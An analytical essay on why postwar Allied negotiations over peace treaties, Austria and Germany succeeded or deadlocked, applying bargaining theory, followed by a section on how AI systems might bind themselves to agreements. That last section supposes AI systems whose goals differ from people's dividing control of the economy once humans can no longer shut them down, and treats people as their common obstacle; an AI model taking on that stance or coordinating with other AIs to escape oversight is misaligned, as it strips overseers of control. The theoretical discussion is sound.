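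French demands made agreement even harder. France wanted German coal at once, but Marshall explained that repairing the damaged mines required steel, and making steel used coal, so repairs would leave less coal to export for a while. German factories would also have needed coal to produce the reparations the Soviet Union demanded. On 31 March Marshall told the Council that the French and Soviet demands were incompatible.

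### Stalin on the Weimar constitution

The ministers were closer on the form of a German government than they sounded in public. Marshall told Americans that the Soviet plan was "adapted to the seizure of absolute control". But Stalin told Bevin he wanted to revive parts of the constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, with state parliaments, two national chambers and no ministries for the army or navy. He would leave out the article that had given the president almost absolute power. Bevin said he saw no big difference between this and his own plan, and both men thought agreement possible.

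Bevin may have been exaggerating out of politeness, and politics in the Soviet zone was far from free. The Western governments would not have known from a written constitution who would actually control the police. Still, the conversation suggests that Germany's constitution alone would not have stopped the ministers from reaching agreement.

Bevin also suggested a way round the quarrel over the Ruhr. If the four powers created a central administration for the whole German economy, he would put the Ruhr under it on the same terms as every other region. Britain and the Soviet Union would then each know what was happening in the other's zone. Stalin called this a new approach and said he needed to think about it.

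Stalin said he would also accept Byrnes's disarmament pact in principle, with amendments. According to The Press's *Preventing German Rearmament* (1947), American officials rejected the amendments partly because they included four-power control of the Ruhr. Marshall thought the amendments turned a simple pact into a complicated peace treaty.

The ministers also disagreed about Germany's eastern border. Poland was governing the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers. Before the war, that land had supplied more than a fifth of Germany's food. At Potsdam the leaders had said that the final border "should await the peace settlement". Molotov now argued that they had in fact settled it and left only the formalities, but Marshall disagreed.

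### What counted as German in Austria

The Austrian treaty was much closer to completion. The Soviet Union wanted Austria to pay reparations and give Carinthia, a southern province, to Yugoslavia, and the other three powers opposed both demands. But according to Marshall, the Soviets cared far more about the "German assets".

The Potsdam agreement had given the Soviet Union German property in eastern Austria without defining "German property". A great deal of property had changed hands after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. A Viennese factory owner, for example, might have sold to a German firm that year for a tenth of the factory's value because he was afraid to refuse. The Western powers said that such an owner had sold under duress, so the factory was not really German. The Soviets refused to consider duress, so in their view the factory now belonged to them.

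The Soviets also refused mediation of disputes over particular properties and would not clearly accept that Austrian law applied to whatever they received. Marshall said that on these terms Austria would be a puppet state. Later that year, *Memorandum from V. Semyonov to Comrade V.M. Molotov* (Semyonov, 1947) reported that Austrian officials had been saying they would not honour the obligation once they had their treaty, so the Soviet Union wanted guarantees. This was a commitment problem, because the Soviet army was the best guarantee available and the treaty would require it to leave.

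The ministers left the question to a commission in Vienna, which met 85 times between May and October without solving it.

### Stalin counsels patience

Marshall called on Stalin on the evening of 15 April and said he was "very concerned and somewhat depressed" by the misunderstandings and differences that the conference had revealed. By Marshall's account, Stalin compared the session to the first skirmishes of reconnaissance forces. He said that people usually exhausted themselves in dispute and then recognised that they had to compromise. He thought compromise was possible on all the main questions, including reparations and economic unity, and advised Marshall to be patient.

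Marshall repeated this to the American public on 28 April and said he hoped Stalin was right. But Europe was recovering more slowly than expected. "The patient is sinking while the doctors deliberate," he said, and he would not wait for "compromise through exhaustion". According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), he had privately decided that the Soviets were trying to bring about "a complete breakdown in Europe".

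*New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) draws on Soviet archives that Marshall could not have seen. Parrish found that until the summer of 1947 Stalin apparently still hoped to negotiate a settlement on Germany, though the evidence was incomplete. Stalin knew that the Soviet Union was much weaker than the United States and mainly wanted to keep what it had won.

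His advice may therefore have been sincere, and it matched his experience, since the treaties with the minor Axis states had come after more than a year of quarrelling. But he also had little to lose by waiting. The Soviet Union took goods out of its zone every month the talks went on, while the United States and Britain put money into theirs. Marshall therefore had good reason not to wait, even if the advice was sincere.

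By about 29 April Marshall had ordered George Kennan, a diplomat and expert on the Soviet Union, to set up a Policy Planning Staff, as Kennan recalled in a comment on his lecture *Problems of US Foreign Policy after Moscow* (1947). On 5 June Marshall offered American aid for European recovery, which became the Marshall Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the offer in July.

### London, with no agreed agenda

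By autumn Soviet officials expected the next session to fail. In *Memorandum from V. Semyonov and A. Smirnov to Comrade V.M. Molotov*, dated 1 November, Semyonov and Smirnov (1947), two of the officials responsible for German affairs, predicted minor decisions at best, followed by the partition of Germany in practice. They did not think the Americans and British had yet decided to set up a West German state, because that would cost them influence in the Soviet zone. They advised Molotov to base his proposals on what the four powers had already agreed, which they wrote would be hard for the West to accept or reject. A week later Semyonov saw no reason to change the positions the delegation had taken in Moscow.

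The ministers met at Lancaster House on 25 November and argued about what to discuss first. The Western ministers wanted to begin with Austria, where agreement was close, but Molotov wanted to start with the procedure for the German treaty and leave Austria until last. Bevin asked him whether Austria would have to wait if they failed to agree on Germany. According to the State Department's *The United States Delegation at the Council of Foreign Ministers* (1947), Molotov did not answer, and said the other three were trying to force him to agree.

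The ministers spent most of the first ten days on procedure. They could not agree on whether Germany needed a central government before a peace conference could meet, or on who should sit on the treaty committees. On 6 December they got stuck over which document to use as a basis for discussing the German economy.

The next evening Bevin and Bidault dined with Marshall at the American embassy and discussed how the conference might end. Marshall (1947) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State* that Bevin did not mind whether it broke down over procedure or substance, since Parliament was disgusted with it anyway. Bidault was also indifferent. But Marshall expected Americans to applaud a break at first and then have second thoughts, so he wanted the break to come over something important, after a clear effort to agree. He planned to ask Molotov how Germany could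 pay 10 billion dollars and still support itself.

Molotov surprised the other ministers on 8 December with a full set of proposals. He proposed that Germany pay the Soviet Union 10 billion dollars by 1965, including Poland's share. The merger of the British and American zones would be void. The powers would remove the barriers between the zones only after they had set up central German departments and decided how Germany would meet its reparations and other main obligations.

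Marshall asked whether this meant there could be no economic unity until the others accepted the 10 billion. According to the State Department, Molotov said it did not, but that they should consider the two questions together. His own paper was stricter, putting the reparations procedure before the removal of the barriers. Lord Pakenham, standing in for Bevin, who was ill, said Britain had never accepted the figure and would not consider it now.

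Marshall then made a proposal that was just as hard for the other side to accept. From 1 January 1948, nothing would leave Germany except in return for fair economic value, apart from agreed deliveries of factory equipment. If they could not decide this at once, he said, "we are wasting our time, when there is no time to waste" (The Press' *General Marshall's Speech*, 1947). The Soviet Union would have had to stop taking goods from its zone immediately, with no promise of anything later. Molotov wanted reparations settled before he opened his zone, but Marshall would not discuss what Germany owed until the removals stopped.

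### Adjournment

On 15 December Marshall proposed that the Council adjourn, and the others agreed without setting a date for another meeting. *Foreign Ministers Reach Deadlock* reports that in his closing statement he called the difference over reparations fundamental. He said the Soviet Union had calculated its 10 billion dollar claim at 1938 prices, so the real figure was at least 15 billion. He also objected that the Soviets were asking for an agreement while still refusing to say what they had already taken.

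The Gisborne Herald's *Sudden and Dramatic Ending* (1947) reported Moscow radio's claim that the Western ministers had never intended the conference to succeed and that America had planned all along to split off western Germany. The dinner on 7 December gives the charge some support, since by then the three Western ministers were thinking mainly about how the conference's failure would look. But Molotov's advisers had expected the session to fail before it began, and they too had thought about how that would look. Neither side made an offer much better than its last.

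A few days later Bevin told the House of Commons, "We cannot go on as we have been" (The China Mail's *Sequel to Big Four Break*, 1947). Time's *The Nations Umbrellas Broken Glass* had already reported that everyone expected the American, British and French zones to draw closer together. In 1949 they became the Federal Republic of Germany, and the Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic. The foreign ministers met again in Paris that spring but could not agree on reuniting the country.

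### Austria's treaty

In January 1948 the Soviet Union halved its claims in Austria. It still wanted two thirds of current oil production, the right to exploit two thirds of the undeveloped oil areas in the east for 25 years, and refineries able to process 450,000 tons of crude a year, according to *Council of Foreign Ministers*. This was progress, because the powers could bargain over quantities more easily than over the meaning of duress, but the treaty took another seven years.

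The lack of a treaty on Austria suited Stalin. Soviet managers were running the disputed oilfields and factories there, and Soviet troops could also stay in Hungary and Romania.

Stalin had died in 1953, and his successors wanted better relations with the West. By the spring of 1955 West Germany was about to join NATO, so holding up the Austrian treaty no longer gave the Soviet Union any leverage over Germany. Unlike Germany, Austria had a single government, which all four powers had recognised since the first winter after the war. In April its leaders went to Moscow and negotiated for themselves. They promised that Austria would stay neutral, which would keep it out of NATO, and the Soviet Union agreed to hand back the oilfields, refineries and factories. In return Austria would deliver goods worth 150 million dollars and ten million tons of oil over several years. The powers never agreed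 on which property had been German, but with a fixed price they no longer needed to.

The four foreign ministers and their Austrian colleague signed the treaty in Vienna on 15 May 1955. Relations over Germany had not improved. On 7 May the Soviet Union had renounced its wartime alliance with Britain because West Germany was joining NATO. On 14 May it had signed the Warsaw Pact with its Eastern European allies, which gave it new grounds for keeping troops in Hungary and Romania. The troops left Romania in 1958 and Hungary in 1991.

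## Why some bargains succeeded and others deadlocked

In December 1946 four governments finished five peace treaties under a rule that let any of them say no. A year later the same four governments, under the same rule, gave up on Germany. The rest of the record is just as uneven:

| Case | What the parties shared | Who could block | Default outcome | Fallback procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
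| Security Council voting rule, 1944–45 | A wish to have every great power in the United Nations | Each of the Big Three | No United Nations, or one without a great power | None | A veto on action but not on discussion |
| Drafting procedure, the Balkans and Japan, 1945 | A wish for peace treaties | Each minister present | Each army stays in charge where it is | A three-power meeting in Moscow | Failure in London, agreement in Moscow |
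| Five peace treaties, 1946 | A wish to end the state of war and fix borders | The powers drafting each treaty | Troops stay and some governments go unrecognised | A 21-nation conference that could only recommend | Five treaties |
| Italy's colonies, 1947–49 | A promise to settle the matter within a year | Any of the four powers, until September 1948 | Britain and France go on governing | The General Assembly, whose recommendation the four had promised to accept | Independence for Libya |
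| A UN army, 1946–48 | Agreement on 25 of 41 articles | Each permanent member | Each keeps its forces to itself | None | No army |
| Germany, 1947 | Fear of a rearmed Germany | Each of the four occupying powers | Each runs its own zone, and Britain and the United States merge theirs | None | No treaty, and two German states by 1949 |

Six cases can't prove much, especially when the same few governments took part in all of them, but they are enough to rule out some explanations that sound convincing for a single case.

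### Counting the vetoes

A common explanation for deadlock is that too many governments could say no. Tsebelis (1995) made this idea more exact in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. He defined a *veto player* as anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when their aims are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Tsebelis was comparing presidents, parliaments and parties, but the definition also fits foreign ministers.

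The distance between the parties' positions explains more of the difference between 1946 and 1947 than the number of vetoes, which did not change. A party with a veto whose position lies between those of two others makes agreement no harder, since it will accept anything that both of them prefer to the status quo. France was in that position over Trieste, where the border Bidault proposed ran between the Western and Soviet ones. Over Germany, France had its own demands on coal, the Ruhr and the central government, so its veto mattered in 1947 in a way that it hadn't the year before.

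Internal unity also made agreement harder, as Tsebelis describes. In September 1945 Molotov was looking for a trade over the Balkans and Japan, but Stalin forbade it. A Soviet delegation with more room for disagreement might have made more progress in London, though Byrnes was not offering much.

The number of participants is a weaker explanation. Three ministers reached agreement in Moscow after five had failed to in London, and Stalin thought the two extra ministers had done harm. But the ministers in Moscow also had more to trade. In 1946, the four powers completed the treaties even though twenty-one delegations had debated them in public.

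The best evidence against the unanimity rule comes from Libya, where the same four governments could not agree until they lost their vetoes. The case against the rule is weaker for Germany. Even if the Council had decided German questions by majority vote in 1947 and the Soviet Union had lost three to one, the Soviet army would still have been in eastern Germany.

### Why governments choose unanimity

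Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, asked which voting rule an international organization's members would actually follow, given that no one can force a sovereign state to carry out a decision it voted against. Most theories of voting instead assume that the losers comply.

An earlier version, Maggi and Morelli (2003), contains a small example. Two governments are considering a joint project that works only if both take part. It brings each of them a benefit of 1, and it costs a willing government 0.5 and a reluctant one 1.2. If one is willing and the other reluctant, going ahead gives the first a gain of 0.5 and the second a loss of 0.2, for a combined gain of 0.3. Over many projects, with each government sometimes reluctant, both would do better by going ahead whenever either wanted to.

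But the reluctant government can avoid losing 0.2 today by staying out. Suppose each government has an even chance of being willing to join each project. If projects go ahead whenever either is willing, each government gains an average of 0.2 per project, compared with 0.125 if both must agree. If one refusal ends all cooperation, the reluctant government gives up an average of 0.2 on every future project to avoid losing 0.2 now. It will therefore go along only if it expects at least one more project. Unanimity blocks some worthwhile projects, but it needs no enforcement because no government has to act against its own interest. The rule can therefore last even when the members expect no future together.

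Members are more tempted to refuse when the stakes are higher. In the model, the best arrangement for members who care moderately about the future is unanimity on sensitive questions and majority voting on technical ones. The Charter's voting rule comes close, since it allows a veto on action but not on procedure. The four powers' promise over Italy's colonies also fits the model, since none of them thought Libya was worth a war.

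The model also assumes that members do not know in advance whether they will be in the majority on future questions. In 1944 Stalin knew he would be in the minority. A government in that position gains little or nothing from majority rule, so it has even more reason to insist on a veto than the model implies. This makes it hard to treat the veto as the original cause of deadlock. The governments wanted it because they already expected to disagree and knew nobody could make them comply.

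### Two bad deals that make a good one

The parties' aims were incompatible on a great many points in 1946, and they still reached agreement by settling several disputes together. An example with invented payoffs shows how this can work. East and West have two disputes, and no agreement is worth 0 to each of them:

| Proposal | East's gain | West's gain |
|---|---|---|
| West recognises a government that East has installed | +5 | −2 |
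| East drops its ally's claim to a port | −3 | +6 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 |

Two proposals that would each be vetoed alone, one by the West and the other by the East, can be acceptable to both sides as a package. Stalin had something like this in mind in June 1946, when he made his retreat over Trieste conditional on settling other questions, including Bulgaria.

Suppose the proposals stay the same but the default outcome changes. East's army takes goods worth 3 from territory it holds, and an agreement would end this. The package gives East only 2, so East would lose by accepting it. West can still save the deal by paying East another 2. East then gets 4 and West keeps 2, so both do better than they would without an agreement.

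Now suppose that West has meanwhile combined the territories it holds, a gain worth 4 to it that an agreement would also undo. The two sides then have 7 between them without a deal and 6 with one, so no payment from one to the other could make both better off with a deal. The package fails even though the disputes are the same and neither side has become more stubborn.

By 1947 both changes had happened in Germany. The Soviet Union was taking goods out of its zone, and Britain and the United States had merged theirs. The real values are unknown, and anyone can choose numbers afterward that fit the outcome. Austria is a better test. The same four powers, with the same vetoes, argued about the same oilfields for years. They settled in the spring of 1955, soon after delay had stopped giving the Soviet Union any leverage over Germany. Stalin's death is a rival explanation, but it came two years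 before the treaty.

The merged zones were an outside option, but such options do not always prevent agreement. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower that needs other states' consent to act through the Council but can also act outside it, alone or with an ally. This ability helps it win agreements that the others would otherwise veto, although it seldom gets exactly what it wants. If the others are unsure whether it would act without them, it may end up doing so even when everyone would have preferred a deal.

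Connally's talk of an alliance with Britain and Russia worked this way on the small states at San Francisco. In Germany, the Western option became too good to serve as a threat. In the example, if a merger were worth 1 to West, a deal would still be possible and West could concede a little less to get it. If the merger were worth 4, West would choose it over the deal.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

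Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because fighting is destructive and risky, two states that go to war could usually have found a settlement that both preferred to war. He gave two main reasons why they might fail to reach one. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. The second is that even if they can find a good settlement, they may not trust each other to keep it.

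His argument concerns war, but the first reason applies well to the ten days of bluffing over Trieste in 1946. It probably explains the deadlock over Germany less well, because by the end of 1947 the ministers had spent two long sessions hearing one another's positions.

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) added a reason why even well-informed governments might hold out for years. Other theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon agreed that a long future helps states keep an agreement, but pointed out that they first have to choose one. If the terms will last for decades, states have more reason to hold out for better ones.

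In his simplest model, two states can choose between two deals, one better for each of them, and each waits for the other to give in. If they do not settle at once, the expected wait is

*T* = *d* / (*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*))

Here *d* is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal than from the other one. The two states lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ each year without an agreement, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. Suppose *d* = 1 and each state loses 5 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected wait is one year, and the states have about a 63 per cent chance of settling within that time. If they care more about the future and their discount rate is 2 per cent, the expected wait rises to five years. If the discount rate stays at 10 per cent but each state loses only 0.5 a year, the expected wait is ten years.

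Stalin described much the same process when he advised Marshall to be patient in April 1947. Marshall turned instead to recovery aid and the western zones, which made it easier for the West to go without a German treaty. In the model, making it easier to go without an agreement lengthens the stalemate.

Fearon found similar reasoning later in the Cold War. In a memorandum of June 1955, John Foster Dulles, by then Secretary of State, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Trade negotiators behaved similarly in the Kennedy Round, making their main concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority from Congress ran out. Deadlines the negotiators had set for themselves had little effect. Byrnes's own deadline in Paris also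 passed without agreement, though agreement came only a few days later.

The five peace treaties are a problem for this explanation, because the ministers meant them to last as long as a German one. Expected duration alone therefore can't explain why the ministers agreed on those treaties but deadlocked over Germany. The stakes might, since Germany's future mattered far more than Bulgaria's reparations bill. Fearon also admitted that the theory makes no clear prediction once states can offer compromises between the two deals, as the foreign ministers often could. Depending on the version of the model, states either settle immediately or still hold out.

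### Promises and armies

The negotiations over Germany had a serious commitment problem. In their dispute over reparations, Molotov and Marshall each asked the other to give up something valuable in return for a promise.

Governments can often deal with mistrust by cooperating in small steps and stopping if the other side cheats. Fearon illustrated the limits of this approach with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't help them, because the one who trusts wrongly will be dead. Losing influence over all of Germany would have been very hard to reverse, though it would not have destroyed either side.

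The prospect of a stronger Germany made this worse. Tingley studied bargaining between parties whose strength will change. The party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage. This gives the other party more reason to choose conflict now, especially if it cares a lot about the future. A German government could sign a treaty under occupation and break it twenty years later, when the country was powerful again.

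The treaties of 1946 relied much less on trust. Most of their important terms needed only a single act, such as recognising a government or accepting a border where an army already stood. Reparations took years to pay, but Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria and Finland were small countries close to the Soviet army and would have been unwise to default. The clauses that depended on continuing goodwill did badly. Nobody appointed a governor for Trieste, and the three governments accused of breaking their human rights promises escaped judgment.

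The deadlock over Trieste seems to have been a commitment problem, rather than a result of the difficulty of dividing a city. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Two governments that both want a battleship can draw lots for it, as Molotov suggested in New York, provided that the loser will accept the result. The ministers found a way to share Trieste, but it required three armies to hand over power to a governor, and at different times each side found it more convenient to keep its troops there.

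Which army held a territory explains the terms of these settlements very well. The bargain struck in Moscow in December 1945 left each side in charge of the countries its army held, and the 1954 border at Trieste closely followed the line between the two zones. But military control explains poorly whether the parties reached a settlement at all. Armies occupied Italy and Romania when the powers agreed on peace treaties for them in 1946, and they also occupied Germany when talks over it deadlocked in 1947. Troops did leave Iran, Syria, Lebanon and eventually Austria.

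Germany was different because both sides had armies there and there was no German government to take over. A treaty with Romania or Italy could confirm what one side already controlled, but in Germany all four powers would have had to open their zones to the others. Four armies also occupied Austria, but all four powers recognised its government, and it eventually got its treaty.

### What held the victors together after Napoleon

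Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia also lost their common enemy when they defeated Napoleon in 1815, but they kept cooperating in the Concert of Europe. *From Balance to Concert* (Jervis, 1985) identifies three such periods of cooperation: 1815 to 1854 (strongest until 1822), 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946. All three followed a war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest. Such a war leaves the winners afraid of the loser and of another war, so they are less inclined to exploit one another's weaknesses.

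The first concert lasted much longer than the third partly because France remained undivided. It was still strong enough to frighten its neighbours, who needed each other to restrain it. After 1945 the division of Germany removed the allies' similar need for each other. Bevin foresaw this in May 1946, when he wrote that if Germany were divided, the allies would lose "the one factor which might hold us and the Russians together".

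The statesmen of 1815 also shared a fear of revolution. They believed that wars and revolutions led to each other, so they were careful not to humiliate a rival government in case its people overthrew it. France kept its own government throughout, and the occupying armies left in 1818. The victors of 1945 had no equivalent shared fear, and each side suspected the other of trying to bring its sympathisers to power.

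Jervis gives two more reasons, both about the risk of being cheated. With four or five great powers, the victim of a broken promise could hope for help from the others. In 1945 only two powers really counted, and third countries could do little to protect one from the other. The Soviet Union was also too badly damaged by the war to risk arrangements that would open its territory to Western influence.

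The concert had no charter or voting rule. Its members met when they had something to settle, often told each other their plans, and negotiated jointly with outsiders such as Turkey so that none could make a private deal. They also put limits on themselves in writing. When Britain, France and Russia agreed to press Turkey over Greek independence, each promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights. George Canning, the British Foreign Secretary, still thought conferences were useless when the powers agreed and dangerous when they did not.

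The four ministers met 60 times in 1947, so a lack of meetings was hardly the problem. The written promise to take no special advantage is a more interesting difference. It at least made violations easier to recognize, while the wartime allies had promised one another little more than consultation.

This comparison is weak because only one of Jervis's three concerts lasted. Cooperation also collapsed after 1919, when Germany was still whole, and Jervis attributes that largely to domestic politics in the countries that withdrew. He also acknowledges that the division of Germany was partly a result of the quarrel it is supposed to explain.

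Even so, the loss of a common enemy made bargaining harder. According to Pechatnov, the Soviet leaders understood this by September 1945. They also knew that the Americans now had the atomic bomb, and Stalin thought extra toughness was the best way to reduce its value in negotiations. But Germany was no more of a threat in 1946, when the ministers succeeded, than in 1947, when they failed, so its defeat can't explain which bargains they completed.

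### Do institutions matter?

Political scientists disagree about whether bodies like the Security Council have much influence of their own. John Mearsheimer argues that institutions mostly mirror the distribution of power. In his view, strong states create them to serve their own interests and ignore them when they conflict with those interests. John Ikenberry argues that institutions can restrain even the strongest state. He thinks a victor may want such limits after a war because they give weaker states less reason to fear it and secure an order that will still suit it when its advantage has gone.

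Germany, the UN army that was never formed, the human rights commissions that never met and the Moscow bargain all support Mearsheimer's view. Libya is the best case for Ikenberry's, since Britain gave way to a body in which it had one vote out of more than fifty. Mearsheimer could reply that Britain lost little by it.

Byrnes's proposed treaty to keep Germany disarmed was the kind of offer Ikenberry has in mind, since it would have tied the United States to Europe for at least twenty years. Stalin saw it as a way for the Americans to gain a permanent say there. A state that receives an offer of self-restraint has to decide whether it is really a bid for influence. The United States had more success with Western European governments, which wanted it to stay.

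A good record of compliance can make institutions look stronger than they are. Fearon discusses an argument by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states only make agreements as demanding as they expect to be able to enforce. If so, most treaties will hold even when the institutions around them are weak. The territorial terms of the 1947 treaties mostly held, but the armies had already settled many of them.

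International bodies may also have a more modest influence, through information. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability*, observed that since the Gulf War of 1991 states have acted as if failing to win the Council's approval for the use of force would harm them. He argued that governments and citizens mainly want political reassurance about the consequences of a military adventure, more than an independent judgment of whether it is right. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, similarly argued that a powerful state can show others what it intends by working through a body whose members have different interests.

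On this account, the Security Council is useful because its members can refuse approval. If it always agreed with the United States, its approval would reassure nobody. This fits the Iranian case of 1946 fairly well, since the Council's main achievement there was getting the Soviet Union to promise publicly to leave.

### The case for preventing a vote

Some defenders of the veto think the blocked votes were its main achievement. *Majority Rule vs. Great Power Agreement in the United Nations* (1955) sets out five arguments that supporters had used since the San Francisco conference. They argued that the veto makes the great powers negotiate before they vote, keeps small and medium-sized states from voting a great power into a war, and stops controversial changes that might set the great powers against each other. They also argued that it protects a minority's vital interests and gives that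 minority leverage in bargaining.

The safety-valve argument is the most persuasive of these. Under majority rule, the Council could have ordered sanctions or force against the Soviet Union, which would have had to submit, leave or resist. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 and lost whatever influence it had over Moscow. Maggi and Morelli's model supports this argument, since members have a reason to defy a rule that requires them to act against their vital interests.

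It is much harder to show that the veto prevented a war. It probably did more to keep the great powers in the organisation than to stop them fighting each other. The Council had no army, so without the veto a majority could have voted for force against a great power without being able to supply it. The Soviet Union ignored the Assembly's vote on Hungary in 1956. Nuclear weapons also gave the great powers a far stronger reason to avoid war with each other.

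The safety-valve argument also cannot justify most of the early vetoes. Admitting Finland to the United Nations or sending observers to the Greek frontier would not have forced any great power into a war. *Majority Rule vs. Great Power Agreement in the United Nations* treats France's August 1947 veto over the ceasefire in Indonesia as an abuse because no vital French interest was directly involved. France feared setting a precedent for its own colonial war in Indochina.

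At San Francisco, the Mexican delegate complained that the new world order would stamp out the mice and leave the lions unrestrained. As the 1955 article points out, he did not foresee how hard it would be to act against a small state that a great power protected. The Soviet Union vetoed the Security Council's judgment against Albania, one of the smallest states in Europe, over the Corfu mines.

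## Could AI systems bind themselves to an agreement?

Suppose several AI systems run large parts of the economy, each with its own computers, money and factories. Their goals differ from ours and from one another's. People can still shut down or retrain any of them, and the systems cooperate partly because they all face that constraint. Once the constraint disappears, the systems have to divide what they jointly control, with no court or police force above them.

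*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why people might be a common obstacle for AI systems that share little else. The law treats an AI system as property, so its owner may delete or reprogram it if its goals only partly match the owner's, and the courts and police would support the owner. Any system with goals of its own therefore has something to lose. The wartime allies also faced a common danger, Germany, and put off their quarrels because of it.

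AI systems would start from a worse position than the ministers of 1945 in one respect. Governments last for decades and have reputations to protect, but people can start or stop an AI agent at will. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that promises from such agents may be only "cheap talk" for this reason. But theorists have also proposed ways of binding software that nobody could have used on the ministers.

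### Programs that read each other

Imagine that two systems, A and B, can each reach the other's data centres. Each must decide, once and at the same moment, whether to leave the other's machines alone (cooperate) or seize them (defect). The payoffs, with A's first, come from Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
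|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The neighbours with the well and the gate avoided this because they would meet again the next week, but A and B won't meet again.

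In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has the players of this game hand in computer programs that can read each other before they act. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. If A and B both hand it in, they both cooperate and get 3. If B hands in anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the agreement is self-enforcing even though the players never meet again. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

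The trouble is that one extra space in B's program would make A's program defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a sturdier program with two steps:

1. With a small probability *ε*, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program to find out what it would do against this one, and do the same.

Without the first step, A would simulate B simulating A, and so on for ever. If *ε* is 0.1, each run has a one in ten chance of stopping at that step. After nine nested simulations on average, one program cooperates blindly and every program back up the chain copies it, so both players cooperate.

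B can't do better with a different program. If B's program cooperates with probability *q*, A's cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*q*. From the table, B's average payoff is 1, plus three times A's probability of cooperating, minus *q*, which comes to 1.3 + 1.7*q*. B therefore gets 1.3 by always defecting, 2.15 by cooperating half the time and 3 by always cooperating. Always cooperating remains B's best choice for any *ε* below two thirds.

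This program responds only to its opponent's behavior, so harmless differences in wording don't prevent cooperation. Other theorists have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. Oesterheld showed that several of these also cooperate with the simulating program, so the two designers would not have to choose the same method.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that Oesterheld's approach does not generally work for coalitions of three or more members. A program with two opponents to simulate starts two runs, and each of those may start two more, so with *ε* at 0.1 the whole process would finish only about one time in nine. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) designed a version that does finish with more players.

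### Many possible bargains

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support a very wide range of agreements. In the example, they can support any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least 1, the payoff each would get if both defected.

Suppose A's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time if B submits the matching program, which always cooperates, and defects otherwise. A averages 3.4 and B averages 1.8. B still accepts, because 1.8 is better than the 1 it would get otherwise. A could cooperate as little as one time in three, which would leave B with 1. B could make the same demands of A. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that "almost everything can happen".

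Readable programs can therefore enforce a bargain, but the parties still have to agree on one. The programs might even make a bargain harder to reach. If Fearon was right that states hold out longer for terms that will last, the parties have more reason to hold out when nobody can ever break the agreement.

### Reading a neural network

Tennenholtz's program is one line long, but a modern AI system is a neural network with billions of learned numbers. A rival could copy every one of them without learning what the system would do in ten years. Oesterheld asked Filan which programs one can prove things about in practice. Both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for having good beliefs about each other.

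Simulation requires less understanding than proof, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider it more practical. But a simulation shows what a system does in one situation, and a peace treaty has to cover situations nobody has foreseen. The rival must also know that the program it has read is the one that controls the machines. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical and that the parties' commitment methods may be incompatible.

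*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) avoids the difficulty by checking each of the agent's actions instead of inspecting the agent. The agent works inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through it. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

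In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. Its contract lets it commit at most 2,000 euros and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the booking keeps to the contract, and the booking does not go through, even though the Airlock never detects the conflict of interest. Once the agent proves that it has finished the job, the Airlock releases a fee of 300 euros that it has held from the start.

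Something like the Airlock would have been useful in 1947, when Molotov and Marshall each wanted the other to go first. But it controls only what the parties put inside it. Rival powers would have to hand over their armies, or AI systems their data centres, and trust the machinery that held them, which is harder than a family handing over 300 euros and a passport. So far, Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out only the case of one agent under one contract.

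### Secrets on conditions

Even a party that could prove its strength might prefer not to. Di Giovanni and Clifton give an example of two countries disputing a territory, which is easier to follow with some invented numbers.

The territory is worth 100, and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 10. The second country is either weak, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 70 per cent chance. War is therefore worth 20 to it if it is weak and 60 if it is strong, and it will accept any offer at least that good.

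The first country thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the second is strong. If it offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the second country is weak, but when the second country is strong it has to fight and gets only 20. The low offer brings 65 on average, so the first country makes it. A quarter of the time, this leads to a war that wastes 20.

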